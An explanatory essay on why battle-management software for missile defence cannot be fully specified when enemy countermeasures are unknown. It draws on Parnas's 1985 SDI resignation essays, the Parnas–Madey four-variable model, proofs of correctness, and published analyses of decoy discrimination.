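# Incomplete specifications for battle-management software when the enemy's countermeasures are unknown

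## Battle-management software and the dispute of 1985

Battle-management software is the part of a missile defence that connects the sensors to the weapons. It combines data from radars and infrared satellites, identifies and ranks the targets, assigns a weapon to each, and checks whether the shot worked. Computer scientists have argued since 1985 about whether anyone could trust such software in a nuclear attack. The argument began with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American research programme on missile defence that President Reagan announced in March 1983. Much of it concerns the fact that engineers must specify what the software should do before they know what the enemy will do.

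### One attack in three phases

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 40 minutes to fly the 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides such a flight into three phases, and a defence can try to stop the missile or its warhead in any of them.

The boost phase lasts three to five minutes, while the rocket engines burn and give off a bright plume that satellites can easily detect. Once they do, the software has to register the launch, locate its origin, estimate the trajectory and the likely target, and pick a weapon. It has very little time, because an interceptor that starts from land, sea or air must typically leave less than a minute after the defence detects the launch. Hitting the missile in this phase is very valuable, though. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), written for the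 SDI programme, pointed out that the missile is still a single big, fragile target at this stage. Once the engines stop, the missile releases a carrier, the "bus", which sends off about ten warheads, each on a slightly different path, and perhaps decoys as well.

In the midcourse phase, everything then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Spent rocket stages, scraps of insulation and deliberate decoys travel along with the warhead because there is no air to slow the lighter objects. The software must track each object and tell warheads from decoys and debris, a task called discrimination. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990) describes a possible Soviet attack with thousands of missile launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, and about 30 minutes to deal with all of them.

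The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 100 km altitude, and it lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away the light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. At this stage the software can do little more than direct very fast interceptors from bases close to the target. A submarine-launched missile may leave the defence even less time, since its midcourse phase can be extremely brief or absent.

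After every shot, the software must also assess the result to determine whether the warhead needs another interceptor. With weapons that destroy by collision, evidence of a hit arrives only some time after firing.

The Eastport Study Group counted only coordination as battle management. Software inside a satellite could point the sensor and process the images. The battle-management programs would combine several sensors' views of the same object, keep two weapons from shooting at the same missile, and choose midcourse targets so that no single area faced more warheads than its terminal defences could handle.

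The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for the United States Congress, illustrates how much the assignment of weapons matters. Suppose 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 places on the ground. Half of the places face one warhead each and the other half face three each. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If the software picks warheads at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through, so a place facing one warhead survives with probability 1/2 and a place facing three survives with probability 1/8. That saves about 312 places (500 × 1/2 + 500 × 1/8). If the software first protects the places facing one warhead, it saves all 500, and the remaining 500 interceptors can protect 166 of the places facing three, for a total of 666.

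SDI officials called this strategy adaptive preferential defence. It more than doubles the number of survivors without extra interceptors, but only if the software can identify the warheads and where each is going. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviet Union could counter the strategy with warheads that manoeuvre during re-entry.

### Specification, threat model, countermeasure

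Three terms recur throughout the debate, and one invented case can illustrate all of them.

A **specification** describes what the software must do in every situation it may meet and lists the writers' assumptions about its surroundings. For example, it might require the software to assign an interceptor to every missile within 60 seconds of detecting the launch.

A **threat model** is the written set of assumptions about the enemy's weapons, numbers, decoys and tactics. One assumption might be that enemy rockets burn for at least three minutes. The 60-second rule makes sense only under that assumption, which leaves the interceptor two minutes to arrive.

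A **countermeasure** is anything an attacker does to make the defence fail, such as using a rocket that burns out after 100 seconds. The interceptor then comes too late, even though the software meets its deadline every time.

The figures are made up, but the countermeasure is plausible, since the Eastport panel listed fast-burning rockets and decoys among the possible Soviet responses. Threat models also go wrong in practice. In *Missile Defense* (2019), GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, found that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the American system, had relied on some outdated threat information. GAO warned that if nobody validates the models, their flaws may go undetected and affect how the weapons perform.

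### The resignation and the reply

In a speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization ran the research that followed, and in 1985 it convened a Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. The organization asked nine scientists to serve, at $1,000 a day, according to the New York Times report *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). One of them was David Parnas of the University of Victoria in British Columbia, who had spent more than 20 years on software engineering research and more than eight on real-time software for military aircraft.

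Parnas attended the first meeting, thought the problem over, and resigned on 28 June 1985. With his letter he sent eight short essays, which two scientific magazines printed in full later that year. The version that most people cite is Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The essays cover the following ground:

1. Why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A large program has a vast number of distinct states and little repetition among them, so engineers can neither test them all nor rely on small changes having small effects.
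2. Why the SDI software in particular would be untrustworthy.
3. Why the usual way of writing military software, thinking through the steps in the order in which the computer will execute them, breaks down in large systems.
4. Why better software engineering would reduce errors without eliminating them, and why it depends on experience with similar systems, which nobody had.
5. Why artificial intelligence, by which he mostly meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb, would not help.
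6. Why automatic programming, in which a computer generates the program from a specification, would not help either.
7. Why mathematical proofs of correctness could not make the system reliable.
8. Why the SDI was a poor way to pay for research, even for people who expected good research to come out of it.

In his second essay, Parnas argued that nobody can write fire-control software without assuming something about the characteristics of enemy weapons and targets, because those assumptions determine how the program recognises an object, how often it samples its sensors and how it filters out noise. The enemy can change some of these characteristics as late as the day of battle, and nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before then. Parnas therefore expected "subtle but fatal errors" and thought that no one would ever have good grounds for believing that the system worked.

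Commander James Offutt, the official in the SDI office to whom Parnas had addressed his letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. He saw that as a reason to do the research, and he was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

The rest of the panel carried on as the Eastport Study Group, under the computer scientist Danny Cohen, and reported in December 1985. It judged that the software could be built with technology developed "within the next several years", provided that the designers chose a different architecture, with parts that depended less on tight coordination. The panel called battle management the paramount problem of strategic defence, and criticized the existing plans because contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and left the software to be added quickly at the end. It agreed with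 Parnas that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, but thought that a looser design would let engineers infer the behaviour of the whole system from tests of its parts.

The two sides were also judging the software against different goals. Adams traces part of the confusion to Reagan's speech. Parnas took the goal of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" literally, while Cohen counted any progress towards a defence as an achievement. The Eastport panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought they would be useful if they left Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A program could fall well short of making nuclear weapons obsolete and still create that doubt, so some of the apparent disagreement about the software was about its purpose, though I think not all of it was.

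In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisers included both Parnas and the Eastport panel's Charles Seitz, reached a conclusion closer to Parnas's. It saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically when first used in a real war. SDI officials continued to call the software problems manageable.

### Bugs, policy and Golden Dome

Two other arguments are often confused with this one. The more familiar is that large programs contain bugs. Herbert Lin, then a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the press in 1985 that "no program works the first time". That December, Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* warned that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible. Parnas is partly responsible for the confusion, since several of his essays are about ordinary programming errors.

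A bug is a mismatch between a program and its specification, whereas an unknown enemy causes problems in the specification itself. A programmer who never made mistakes would end the argument about bugs, but she would still have to ask somebody what the enemy's decoys look like. Parnas similarly argues in his seventh essay that even a program proven to satisfy its specification might not do what its builders wanted, because the specification could be wrong or incomplete.

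The other argument is that missile defence is bad policy, because it costs too much or pushes rivals into building more weapons. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, argue this way against interceptors in orbit, while the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* presents the same programme as a way to protect Americans from missile attack. Parnas took no side in that debate. He had consulted on weapons projects for years and wrote that his conclusions did not rest on political judgments. People can agree or disagree with him about the software whether they support missile defence or oppose it.

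Golden Dome, the layered defence of the American homeland that President Trump ordered on 27 January 2025, has revived the question. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, says the existing homeland system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. Golden Dome's first stage, due by 2028, has similarly limited aims, but Trump's order also calls for protection against Russia and China, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Stein and colleagues believe both countries could easily field highly effective countermeasures. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* reported in August 2026 that the programme's first large tests concentrated on command and control and on software.

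## Why the specification stays incomplete

Parnas's 1985 essays rely on the idea of a specification without formally defining it. Parnas and Madey supplied a definition ten years later in *Functional documents for computer systems* (1995), which sets out what the documents for any computer system should contain. Their definitions help to locate exactly where an enemy can spoil a specification, though the paper is not about missile defence.

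### The four-variable model

The model describes a system with four groups of quantities. The monitored quantities are things in the world that the system should measure, such as the position and brightness of every rising rocket. The controlled quantities are things it should influence, such as the path of each interceptor. The inputs are the numbers the computer receives from the sensors, and the outputs are the numbers it sends to the weapons. All of these change over time, so the letters m, c, i and o each stand for the complete history of one group during the battle.

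Five relations connect the four groups. A relation here is just a list of the pairs that can go together.

| Relation | Connects | In a missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| NAT (for "nature") | m and c | Which attacks can happen, and what interceptors can physically do about each |
| REQ | m and c | What a correctly working defence would do about each attack |
| IN | m and i | What the sensors may report during each attack |
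| OUT | o and c | What the weapons may do after each command |
| SOF | i and o | Which commands the program gives for each set of sensor reports |

The people who write the requirements describe NAT, REQ, IN and OUT, and the software designers then determine SOF. Their program is acceptable if the following holds for every m, i, o and c:

> If IN(m, i) and SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) and NAT(m, c), then REQ(m, c).

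If the world, the sensors and the weapons behave as described, the program produces a result that the requirements allow.

Parnas and Madey also want REQ to cover every history that NAT allows. This check is useful and might catch a writer who forgot to consider two launches in the same second, but it only compares one part of the document with another. The writers decide what goes into NAT, and the designers may assume that anything outside it will never occur.

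The invented 60-second rule for assigning an interceptor assumed that enemy rockets burn for at least three minutes. A rocket that burns out after 100 seconds is outside NAT. The "if" part of the condition is then false, so the whole condition is true no matter what the program does. The program could assign an interceptor too late, assign none, or switch itself off and still count as correct.

A program can't be expected to meet its requirements when a sensor is dead, so Parnas and Madey suggest writing additional, weaker versions of the specification's relations for such cases. These still require the program to do something sensible when a device is broken. But someone has to anticipate the failure before writing a relation for it, and an attacker can look for a failure that nobody anticipated and cause it deliberately.

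The enemy's choices enter the model mainly through NAT and IN. Attackers choose their rockets, how many to launch and which paths to use, all of which belongs to NAT. They also influence IN, for example by jamming a radar or changing what a warhead looks like to a sensor. Parnas and Madey mention in a footnote that engineers often cannot monitor the quantity they care about and have to monitor a related one instead. This is a central difficulty for missile defence. The software must identify which objects carry a nuclear weapon, but the sensors measure things like temperature and radar echoes, and the enemy's engineers have some control over how those measurements relate to what is inside an object.

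Parnas had put the same problem first in his 1985 list of the characteristics of SDI software. The system would have to aim at targets whose ballistic characteristics nobody could know for certain before the battle, and distinguish them from decoys whose characteristics were also unknown. His second item was that nobody could predict how the communication channels would behave under attack or which parts of the system would still work. This adds uncertainty about OUT and about the computers that run the program.

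### Assumptions inside a tracking program

Engineers cannot leave NAT and IN blank until the war starts, because the code contains numbers that depend on them. Parnas named recognition algorithms, sampling periods and noise filters as parts of the software where such numbers appear. He did not work through examples, but made-up figures can show how each depends on the target.

A recognition algorithm compares sensor reports with a stored description of a missile. Suppose the program counts a hot spot as a missile once it stays above a certain brightness for ten seconds, which excludes brief reflections of sunlight. The rule works only if enemy rockets are at least that bright. If the enemy finds a fuel that burns more dimly, the program will miss the launch. The engineers could lower the threshold, but then the program would count more reflections as missiles.

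The sampling period is the time between two looks at the same object. A radar that tracks thousands of objects can look at each one only occasionally, so the program predicts where the object will be next and searches a small area there. If the object unexpectedly accelerates at a, after T seconds it will be ½aT² away from the prediction. With two seconds between looks, an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared puts the object 20 metres off, and 100 puts it 200 metres off. A program that searches within 50 metres will find the object in the first case and lose it in the second. Looking every second would reduce the larger error to 50 metres but double the work for every object. Someone therefore has to decide how sharply a target can turn.

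Noise filters reduce the small random errors in each measurement, often by averaging several measurements. This assumes that quick changes are errors and slow changes are real. Suppose the program averages over ten seconds, and a warhead weaves from side to side once every ten seconds. The swings to the left and right cancel out, and the averaged path is straight. A shorter average would reveal the weaving but also let through a lot more noise.

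No setting of these three is right for every target. A more generous setting always adds false alarms, computing time or noise, and the designers can only decide how much to accept if they have some idea of what targets to expect. Parnas saw a similar problem with the computer's workload, because the targets determine how many calculations the program must keep repeating and how long each one takes. Programmers often build a worst-case schedule into software like this, but he did not think anyone could predict the worst case with confidence.

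### Three kinds of ignorance

It would be too quick to conclude that a specification fails whenever the enemy's plans are unknown. Some kinds of ignorance are quite manageable.

Sometimes specification writers don't know a value but do know its range. They might be sure, for example, that enemy rockets burn for between 100 and 300 seconds. They can then require an adequate response for every burn time in that range. This may be expensive, and there may be no interceptor fast enough for the shortest times, but they will discover these problems while still writing the specification.

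In other cases, planners know the enemy's options but not which one it will choose. The attack may involve jamming, balloons, fast-burning rockets or some mixture of these, and the specification can give a response to each option and each mixture. Ten countermeasures can be used alone or together in 1,023 ways, so the work is large but finite. Adams mentions some questions of this sort that planners of the SDI software had to answer, such as what to do about a Soviet missile headed for East Germany, and the specification can include an answer once someone has raised the question.

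Developers of ordinary software routinely deal with these two kinds of ignorance. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) gives the example of a banking system. Nobody can predict which customers will come, in what order, or how much money they will move. The specification has to cover every possible sequence of transactions, and its writers can manage this because they know what a transaction is.

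The third kind of ignorance concerns countermeasures that nobody has listed. A requirement that begins "for every attack" covers only the attacks that the writers can describe. An unlisted countermeasure might push a familiar quantity outside its expected range, as a rocket that burns for only 60 seconds would. It might also depend on a property outside the monitored quantities. In that case no value of m describes it, and the specification has no range for that property that the writers could widen.

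A false alarm in 1960 illustrates how a specification can be incomplete even without enemy countermeasures. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) recounts how the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles on 5 October. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The officials who assessed the alarm disbelieved it, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

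The designers of the warning system could have looked up the time of every moonrise for the next century, but they had not connected the moon with their radar. A countermeasure can likewise be missing from the list even though everyone has the facts needed to foresee it. A more careful team will probably produce a longer list, but nobody can tell when it is complete because there is no full set of countermeasures to compare it with. Adams writes that developers will try to predict every contingency, that some may not be foreseeable, and that the developers must "somehow" plan for those as well, but he does not explain how.

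### A rule for everything else

Ending the list with a default rule, such as "treat every object you do not recognise as a warhead", would make the specification total, which means that it would give some response to every possible input. It would not guarantee that the response is a good one.

Suppose an attack consists of 2,000 warheads and 98,000 decoys, all disguised in a new way, so that the program recognises none of them. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If the default rule for unrecognised objects is to pick targets at random, about one shot in 50 hits a warhead, so the interceptors destroy about 20 warheads and 1,980 get through. If the default rule is to ignore unrecognised objects, all 2,000 get through, and in both cases the program has met its specification.

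Default rules work well in some other systems. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) describes a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor when certain combinations of measurements are out of bounds. It is safer for the program to mark every measurement as out of bounds at the start and clear each one only after checking it. If the program then stalls halfway, the reactor may shut down unnecessarily, which is annoying but safe, so the engineers did not need to foresee what would cause a stall.

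A nuclear reactor has a safe state that its engineers know in advance. Rushby contrasts such systems with aircraft flight controls, which have no safe alternative to normal service. A missile defence under attack is more like the aircraft, because firing at everything uses up the interceptors, holding fire lets the warheads in, and which is worse depends on the attack.

Firing at everything might be adequate in a small attack, for example if ten unrecognised objects are approaching and the defence has 40 interceptors. But the rule works only if the enemy does not send many more objects. It replaces an assumption about what decoys look like with one about how many there are, and an attacker who learns of the rule can make that assumption false as well.

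The weaker relations that Parnas and Madey proposed for broken equipment have similar limits. In 1985 Parnas wrote that he had seen software cope with the failure of its parts only when past experience showed which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. He thought battle management met none of these conditions.

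### What physics excludes

Another objection is that physics limits what the enemy can do, since warheads must obey the laws of motion. Perhaps the designers could ignore the enemy's plans and include everything that physics allows in NAT, so that no countermeasure could fall outside it.

Physics can supply part of the specification. Once an object is coasting through space, its path depends on its position, its velocity and gravity, so the software can predict where it will be without knowing who built it or what is inside. Even this part is difficult. Parnas pointed out that programs for modelling the earth's gravity field were larger and less tidy than any program he had seen a proof for. But the enemy can't make gravity harder to model.

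The same law also helps the attacker. A balloon and a warhead follow the same kind of path in a vacuum, so the defender cannot tell them apart by their paths. The attacker can also choose from a wide range of shapes, surfaces and temperatures, and no physical law requires a rocket to burn for three minutes. Air resistance eventually separates light decoys from heavy warheads, but only after they re-enter the atmosphere, when less than a minute remains.

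The designers could do without a threat model only if the defence could respond adequately to everything physics allows an attacker to do. If it can respond adequately to only some of it, they have to assume that the attack will fall within that part, and this assumption is itself a threat model. Money and skill narrow the possibilities further, especially for a country with only a few missiles, so a defence against such a country may need to cover much less than a defence against Russia or China. But the designers need intelligence reports to learn what a particular country can afford and build.

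### What an opponent adds

All software meets situations that its designers did not expect. Smith describes traffic lights that detect waiting cars by their metal and often fail to detect bicycles. He once saw the lights change while a tractor was only halfway across the junction. Such oversights can be much more serious. Rushby cites the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and the sociologist Charles Perrow for the claim that most accidents are due to poor foresight in design and requirements, including wrong assumptions and unanticipated states of the environment. People still rely on traffic lights and aircraft, so why should missile defence be any different?

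Unexpected situations can arise by chance, or an opponent can create them. Suppose a specification gives a bad response to one situation in a million. If situations arise by chance, as when a tractor reaches a junction where the lights change too quickly for it, the software will almost always do well. But an opponent who knows which situation it is can produce it every time, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer describes the risk.

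An opponent has to find a weakness before exploiting it. In *Weapon Systems and Information War* (1976), a Boeing study for the Pentagon, Rona concluded that countermeasures depend essentially on knowing the other side's forces and the details of how information moves between them. Attackers have to work to get this knowledge, so secrecy gives a defence some protection.

The enemy can also interfere with what the defence knows. Rona considered "misimprinting" the highest level of countermeasure, in which one side sends a logical but misleading series of messages so that the other learns the wrong rules for its decisions. For instance, a country could fly one kind of decoy in all its missile tests and keep another kind for war. Engineers on the other side might then build their recognition algorithm around decoys that they will never meet. Rona thought such subtle deception was very difficult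 to detect in practice, whereas the victim often notices plain disruption.

Another difference is that the enemy reacts to the software. In Parnas and Madey's model, the environment comes first and programmers fit the program to it. That is reasonable for traffic lights, because bicycles do not change in response to them. An enemy who studies a defence may redesign their missiles to defeat it, and then NAT depends partly on SOF. Rona wanted developers to consider such reactions while a weapon was still a concept. One of Rona's examples was a plan to hide American missiles among many shelters. The Soviet Union might respond with enough small guided warheads to attack all the shelters. Planners can prepare for that response, and then for the response to their preparations. Each round improves the threat model, but the enemy can still respond again.

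If a traffic light ignores bicycles, somebody complains and engineers can fix it the following week. Smith observed that people usually accept programs because they have worked reasonably well in real use for a long time, with some failures along the way. Engineers building a defence against a large nuclear attack may have no earlier failures to learn from.

### What a proof of correctness establishes

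Since the 1960s, computer scientists have developed ways to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In the four-variable model, such a proof would establish the earlier condition that begins "if IN(m, i)" for every history, including those no tester would have tried. But the proof would take NAT and IN as given, so it would not show whether they describe the enemy correctly.

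Smith gives an example of a program that meets its specification but doesn't do what the programmer wanted. She wants to split a number C into two factors, so she specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Then she enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is correct, but she forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. She adds that requirement, and the next version might return −1 and −14.

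She notices these problems because she knows what she wanted and can run the program to see what it does. Smith thought computer scientists should call such proofs "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since they show that two descriptions agree. He argued that there would be no reason to expect a correctness proof of the 1960 warning system to reveal the problem with the moon. The program and its specification would both have rested on the same picture of the world, which left out the moon.

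Smith had argued that every description of the world distorts it somewhat by leaving things out. Ladkin thought this went too far, because a description can leave something out and still be correct. The statement that his jacket is red, for example, is true whether or not he also mentions its size. Ladkin also pointed out that some programs can be proved to do what their users want. One example is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, because the requirement is itself mathematical.

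Ladkin seems to be right about that, but his point does not help much with missile defence. He agreed that the requirements are the logical weak point of a system, and he counted missile early warning among the cases where it may be impossible to establish precisely whether the system matches its users' intentions. He and Smith disagree much less about this kind of software than about software in general.

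Parnas's essay on proofs makes two sorts of objection. Most concern the techniques of the time, and better techniques could answer them. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, and he did not trust long proofs that only the author had read. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it made extremely unrealistic assumptions. His other objection, which better proof techniques do not answer, was that nobody could specify the requirements, so he did not know what a proof would mean even if he had one.

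Proofs can still help indirectly with the threat model. Smith noted that anyone who attempts a proof has to spell out the assumptions behind the program, and often discovers mistakes while doing so. Intelligence analysts could then review the assumptions and say which are out of date. The same assumptions would be much harder to find scattered through millions of lines of code.

### Programs that write programs

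In Parnas's experience, people made mistakes in stating what they wanted a program to do as well as in writing it, so having a computer write the program from the specification would not eliminate errors. He had heard this suggested throughout his career. The oldest paper he knew on "automatic programming" was from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape by hand. In it, Saul Gorn proposed that they type a short code and let the computer punch the holes. People later used the same phrase for languages such as FORTRAN. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one then available. Each new language spared programmers some details and some errors, but they still had to state what they wanted.

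Today's language models fit this history fairly well, with English as the new programming language. Together with better tools for checking proofs, they have weakened the objections about size. Early estimates for the SDI software were around 10 million lines, and Adams reports that some analysts later expected more than 40 million, while the proofs Parnas knew of covered a few hundred. By 1996 Ladkin could cite machine-checked proofs of programs for a commercial microprocessor, and he knew of no good argument that very large systems could never be verified. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Because a computer checks every step of such a proof, it no longer matters much whether other people have read it.

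Ten million lines of code is still more than a thousand times the length of the formally verified seL4 kernel. Language models can now write both code and proofs, but it is hard to say how much of that gap they will close. Even if they closed it, the specification would stay incomplete because the enemy's countermeasures are unknown.

A machine that turned any specification into a flawless program and proved it correct would still reproduce errors in the specification, as would a programmer who never made mistakes. If engineers specified the wrong burn time for the enemy's rockets, the program would be built to stop rockets that the enemy does not have. Parnas thought that the automatic programming of his day was no help when nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification.

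"No help at all" is probably too strong for language models. They can suggest countermeasures as well as write code, and may suggest some that the human experts missed. A model might well have suggested the moon. Engineers could also use language models to update the software more quickly once they learn about a new threat. But nobody can check whether even a longer list of countermeasures is complete, and the attacker can ask a similar model for ideas. Neither a language model nor a proof checker can work out from the specification which of those ideas the attacker has actually built.

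## Telling warheads from decoys

Discrimination is a good example of how a false assumption can make a correct program fail, because the software has to judge what is inside each object from its exterior, which the enemy's engineers designed.

### Why a balloon keeps up with a warhead

The earth pulls on an object of mass m with a force GMm/r², where M is the mass of the earth, r is the distance from its centre and G is a constant. To find the acceleration, divide the force by the object's own mass:

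> a = (GMm/r²) / m = GM/r²

Above the atmosphere, an object's path doesn't depend on its mass, so a balloon and a one-tonne warhead that leave the missile together at the same velocity coast along the same path.

Air resistance separates warheads from decoys only in the last minute of flight, when they meet the atmosphere. The same drag slows a light object more than a heavy one. Kintner (1983), in *Exoatmospheric Ballistic Missile Defense*, a technical analysis written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took 1,000 kg as a typical weight for a warhead and 10 kg for a decoy. If the two have the same shape and size, the decoy loses speed 100 times as fast when they enter the atmosphere.

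### What the sensors can measure

A radar measures an object's distance, its approach speed and the strength of its echo. The echo depends on the object's size, shape and material, and on the radar's viewing angle. Infrared sensors measure the heat radiation an object gives off.

Kintner explained how a defence might use that radiation to estimate mass. An object near room temperature, about 300 kelvin, radiates most strongly at a wavelength of around 10 micrometres. An ideal radiating surface at 300 kelvin is about 1.5 times as bright at 8 micrometres as at 16, while at 260 kelvin the two are nearly equal. This ratio does not depend on the object's size or distance, so the defence can use it to measure temperature. A massive warhead should hold its temperature, whereas a thin decoy should warm or cool quickly. The difference should be clearest when the objects pass into or out of the earth's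 shadow, though an attacker can sometimes choose a launch time that keeps the defence from seeing this.

The software infers surface temperature from brightness, then heat capacity from changes in temperature, then mass from heat capacity, and finally the presence of a bomb from mass. Some of these inferences are weak even when no enemy is trying to deceive the software. For example, a block of metal weighs far more than the same volume of water but takes less heat to warm by the same amount.

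Distance makes warheads harder to tell from decoys. In the system Kintner examined, rockets would lift infrared telescopes above the atmosphere to observe the attack, mostly from more than 1,000 km away. A telescope half a metre across cannot resolve the shape of a metre-wide warhead beyond about 50 km, so it would record each object as a single point of light. It would also have to scan a large part of the sky, so in four minutes it might spend a total of half a second on any one object. The smaller telescope on an interceptor could resolve the warhead's shape at about 10 km, but at their closing speed the two would collide one second later.

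### From a score to a shot

One common method of deciding which objects to intercept combines these measurements into a single score for each object. The program assigns an interceptor to every object whose score is above a threshold and ignores the rest. It can err by ignoring a warhead, which is called a miss, or by firing at a decoy, which is called a false alarm.

Both happen because the scores vary. No two decoys are quite alike, and every measurement contains some error. Suppose the decoys' scores form a bell curve around 0 and the warheads' scores form one around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attack consists of 10 warheads and 90 decoys, and the designers set the threshold at 1.5, halfway between the two averages.

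About 6.7 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.5 standard deviations above its average, and the same share lies more than 1.5 below. On average, the program therefore fails to fire at about 0.7 of the 10 warheads and fires at about 6 of the 90 decoys, using about 15 interceptors in all.

Now the enemy disguises the warheads so that their scores average 0.5 instead of 3. Nobody has touched the program.

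| | Warheads average 3, threshold 1.5 | Warheads average 0.5, threshold 1.5 | Warheads average 0.5, threshold −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads missed (of 10) | 0.7 | 8.4 | 0.7 |
| Decoys fired at (of 90) | 6 | 6 | 76 |
| Interceptors used | 15 | 8 | 85 |

At the old threshold, the program misses about 8.4 warheads. Its operators might not notice, because it reports about eight targets instead of fifteen, which looks like a smaller attack. If they do learn of the disguise and want the old miss rate back, they have to lower the threshold to −1. The program then fires at about 85 of the 100 objects.

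The specification's statement that warheads score around 3 has become false. The software has no bug in any of the three columns, and a proof of correctness would succeed in all of them.

Better programming can't fix this either, because the scores no longer contain most of the information that separated warheads from decoys. Suppose the defence has only 20 interceptors, all of which hit their targets, and the operators know exactly what the enemy has done. Their best use of the scores is to fire at the 20 highest-scoring objects, which destroys about 3.4 warheads, compared with 2 if they pick targets at random.

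Kintner's own model works the same way. He measured the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and called it K, so K falls from 3 to 0.5 in the example above. He then asked how many small interceptors the United States would need to save 200 of its 1,000 missile silos from a Soviet attack with eight warheads per silo and five decoys per warhead. He assumed that an interceptor destroys its target nine times out of ten and that a second defence close to the silos stops some of the warheads that get through.

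The defence needed about 4,400 interceptors with K at 2.5, 6,260 with K at 2, and 8,980 with K at 1.5. With K at 0, when the scores don't help to tell warheads from decoys, his formulas give about 12,800, because the defence has to fire at every object that threatens the protected silos. With K at 2, the best threshold let about 15 per cent of the warheads through unchallenged and still sent more interceptors at decoys than at warheads.

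Kintner warned that these figures were only instructive, since nobody could set the inputs before knowing the threat and designing a real system. He found that the number of interceptors depended most on K, which was also the hardest input to predict with confidence. The calculation of the best threshold has the same weakness, because designers must know both curves to use it and the attacker partly determines both.

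### How an attacker moves the curves

An attacker can make decoys look more like warheads, or make warheads look more like decoys, as in the invented example. The second method, called anti-simulation, is often easier because the attacker can hide the warhead inside a balloon similar to the decoys, instead of making a cheap balloon imitate a complicated object. The attacker can also give every object a different appearance. In Kintner's terms, this widens both curves, so they overlap more even if their averages stay the same.

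Kintner described several ways to keep an object's surface from revealing what is inside. Insulation stops a warhead's heat from reaching the surface. Coatings like those already used on satellites can hold the surface near a chosen temperature, and small heaters can correct any remaining difference. Because the telescope records only a point of light, the attacker needs to control only the total light from the object, not the light from each part of its surface. Kintner thought the most elegant proposal was the physicist Richard Garwin's, which was to put both warheads and decoys inside balloons of metal-coated plastic. In the vacuum of space, the balloons would work like a thermos flask.

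Seventeen years later, Garwin was one of eleven physicists and engineers on a panel organized by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT. The United States was about to decide whether to deploy a National Missile Defense, a system meant to stop attacks by tens of missiles. In *Countermeasures*, Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) assumed the planned system would have every sensor and interceptor due by 2010 or later, and examined how it would perform against three countermeasures.

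One countermeasure was to release the warhead in a balloon together with many empty balloons. The panel concluded that the defence could not pick out the right one in time. Another was to cover the warhead with a cooled shroud, which would make it too faint in the infrared for an interceptor to home in on, even if the software identified it correctly. The last was to divide a biological or chemical weapon among many small bomblets soon after the boost phase. Even a perfect classifier would not help against these, because every bomblet would be a real weapon and there would be too many to intercept.

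Sessler and colleagues concluded that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the planned system. They added that the attacker could have these countermeasures ready before the United States finished even the first stage of the defence. They relied only on physics and published information, and doubted that secret information would have changed their conclusions much.

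In its recent report, the American Physical Society's panel considered a smaller threat of one to ten North Korean missiles. It judged that American defences had little ability to stop them and would probably not improve much within 15 years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, vulnerability to countermeasures was one of the main reasons for the panel's low opinion of midcourse defence. The panel also quoted a 2012 National Academies study, which called discrimination the most formidable challenge of midcourse defence and found that no practical system could avoid it. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* reports that the Missile Defense Agency disagrees with the panel about what the agency's systems can do.

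### What the defence can do about it

Defenders of missile defence have several replies, and some of them are strong.

The defence can use more than one kind of sensor. A coating that deceives an infrared telescope may do nothing to a radar, so the attacker has to disguise several properties at once. If two measurements have independent errors and separate warheads from decoys by K₁ and K₂ standard deviations, the best combination of them gives a separation of √(K₁² + K₂²). In the invented example, a second sensor that still put the warheads 3 standard deviations above the decoys would fully restore the defence, whatever the enemy had done to the first sensor.

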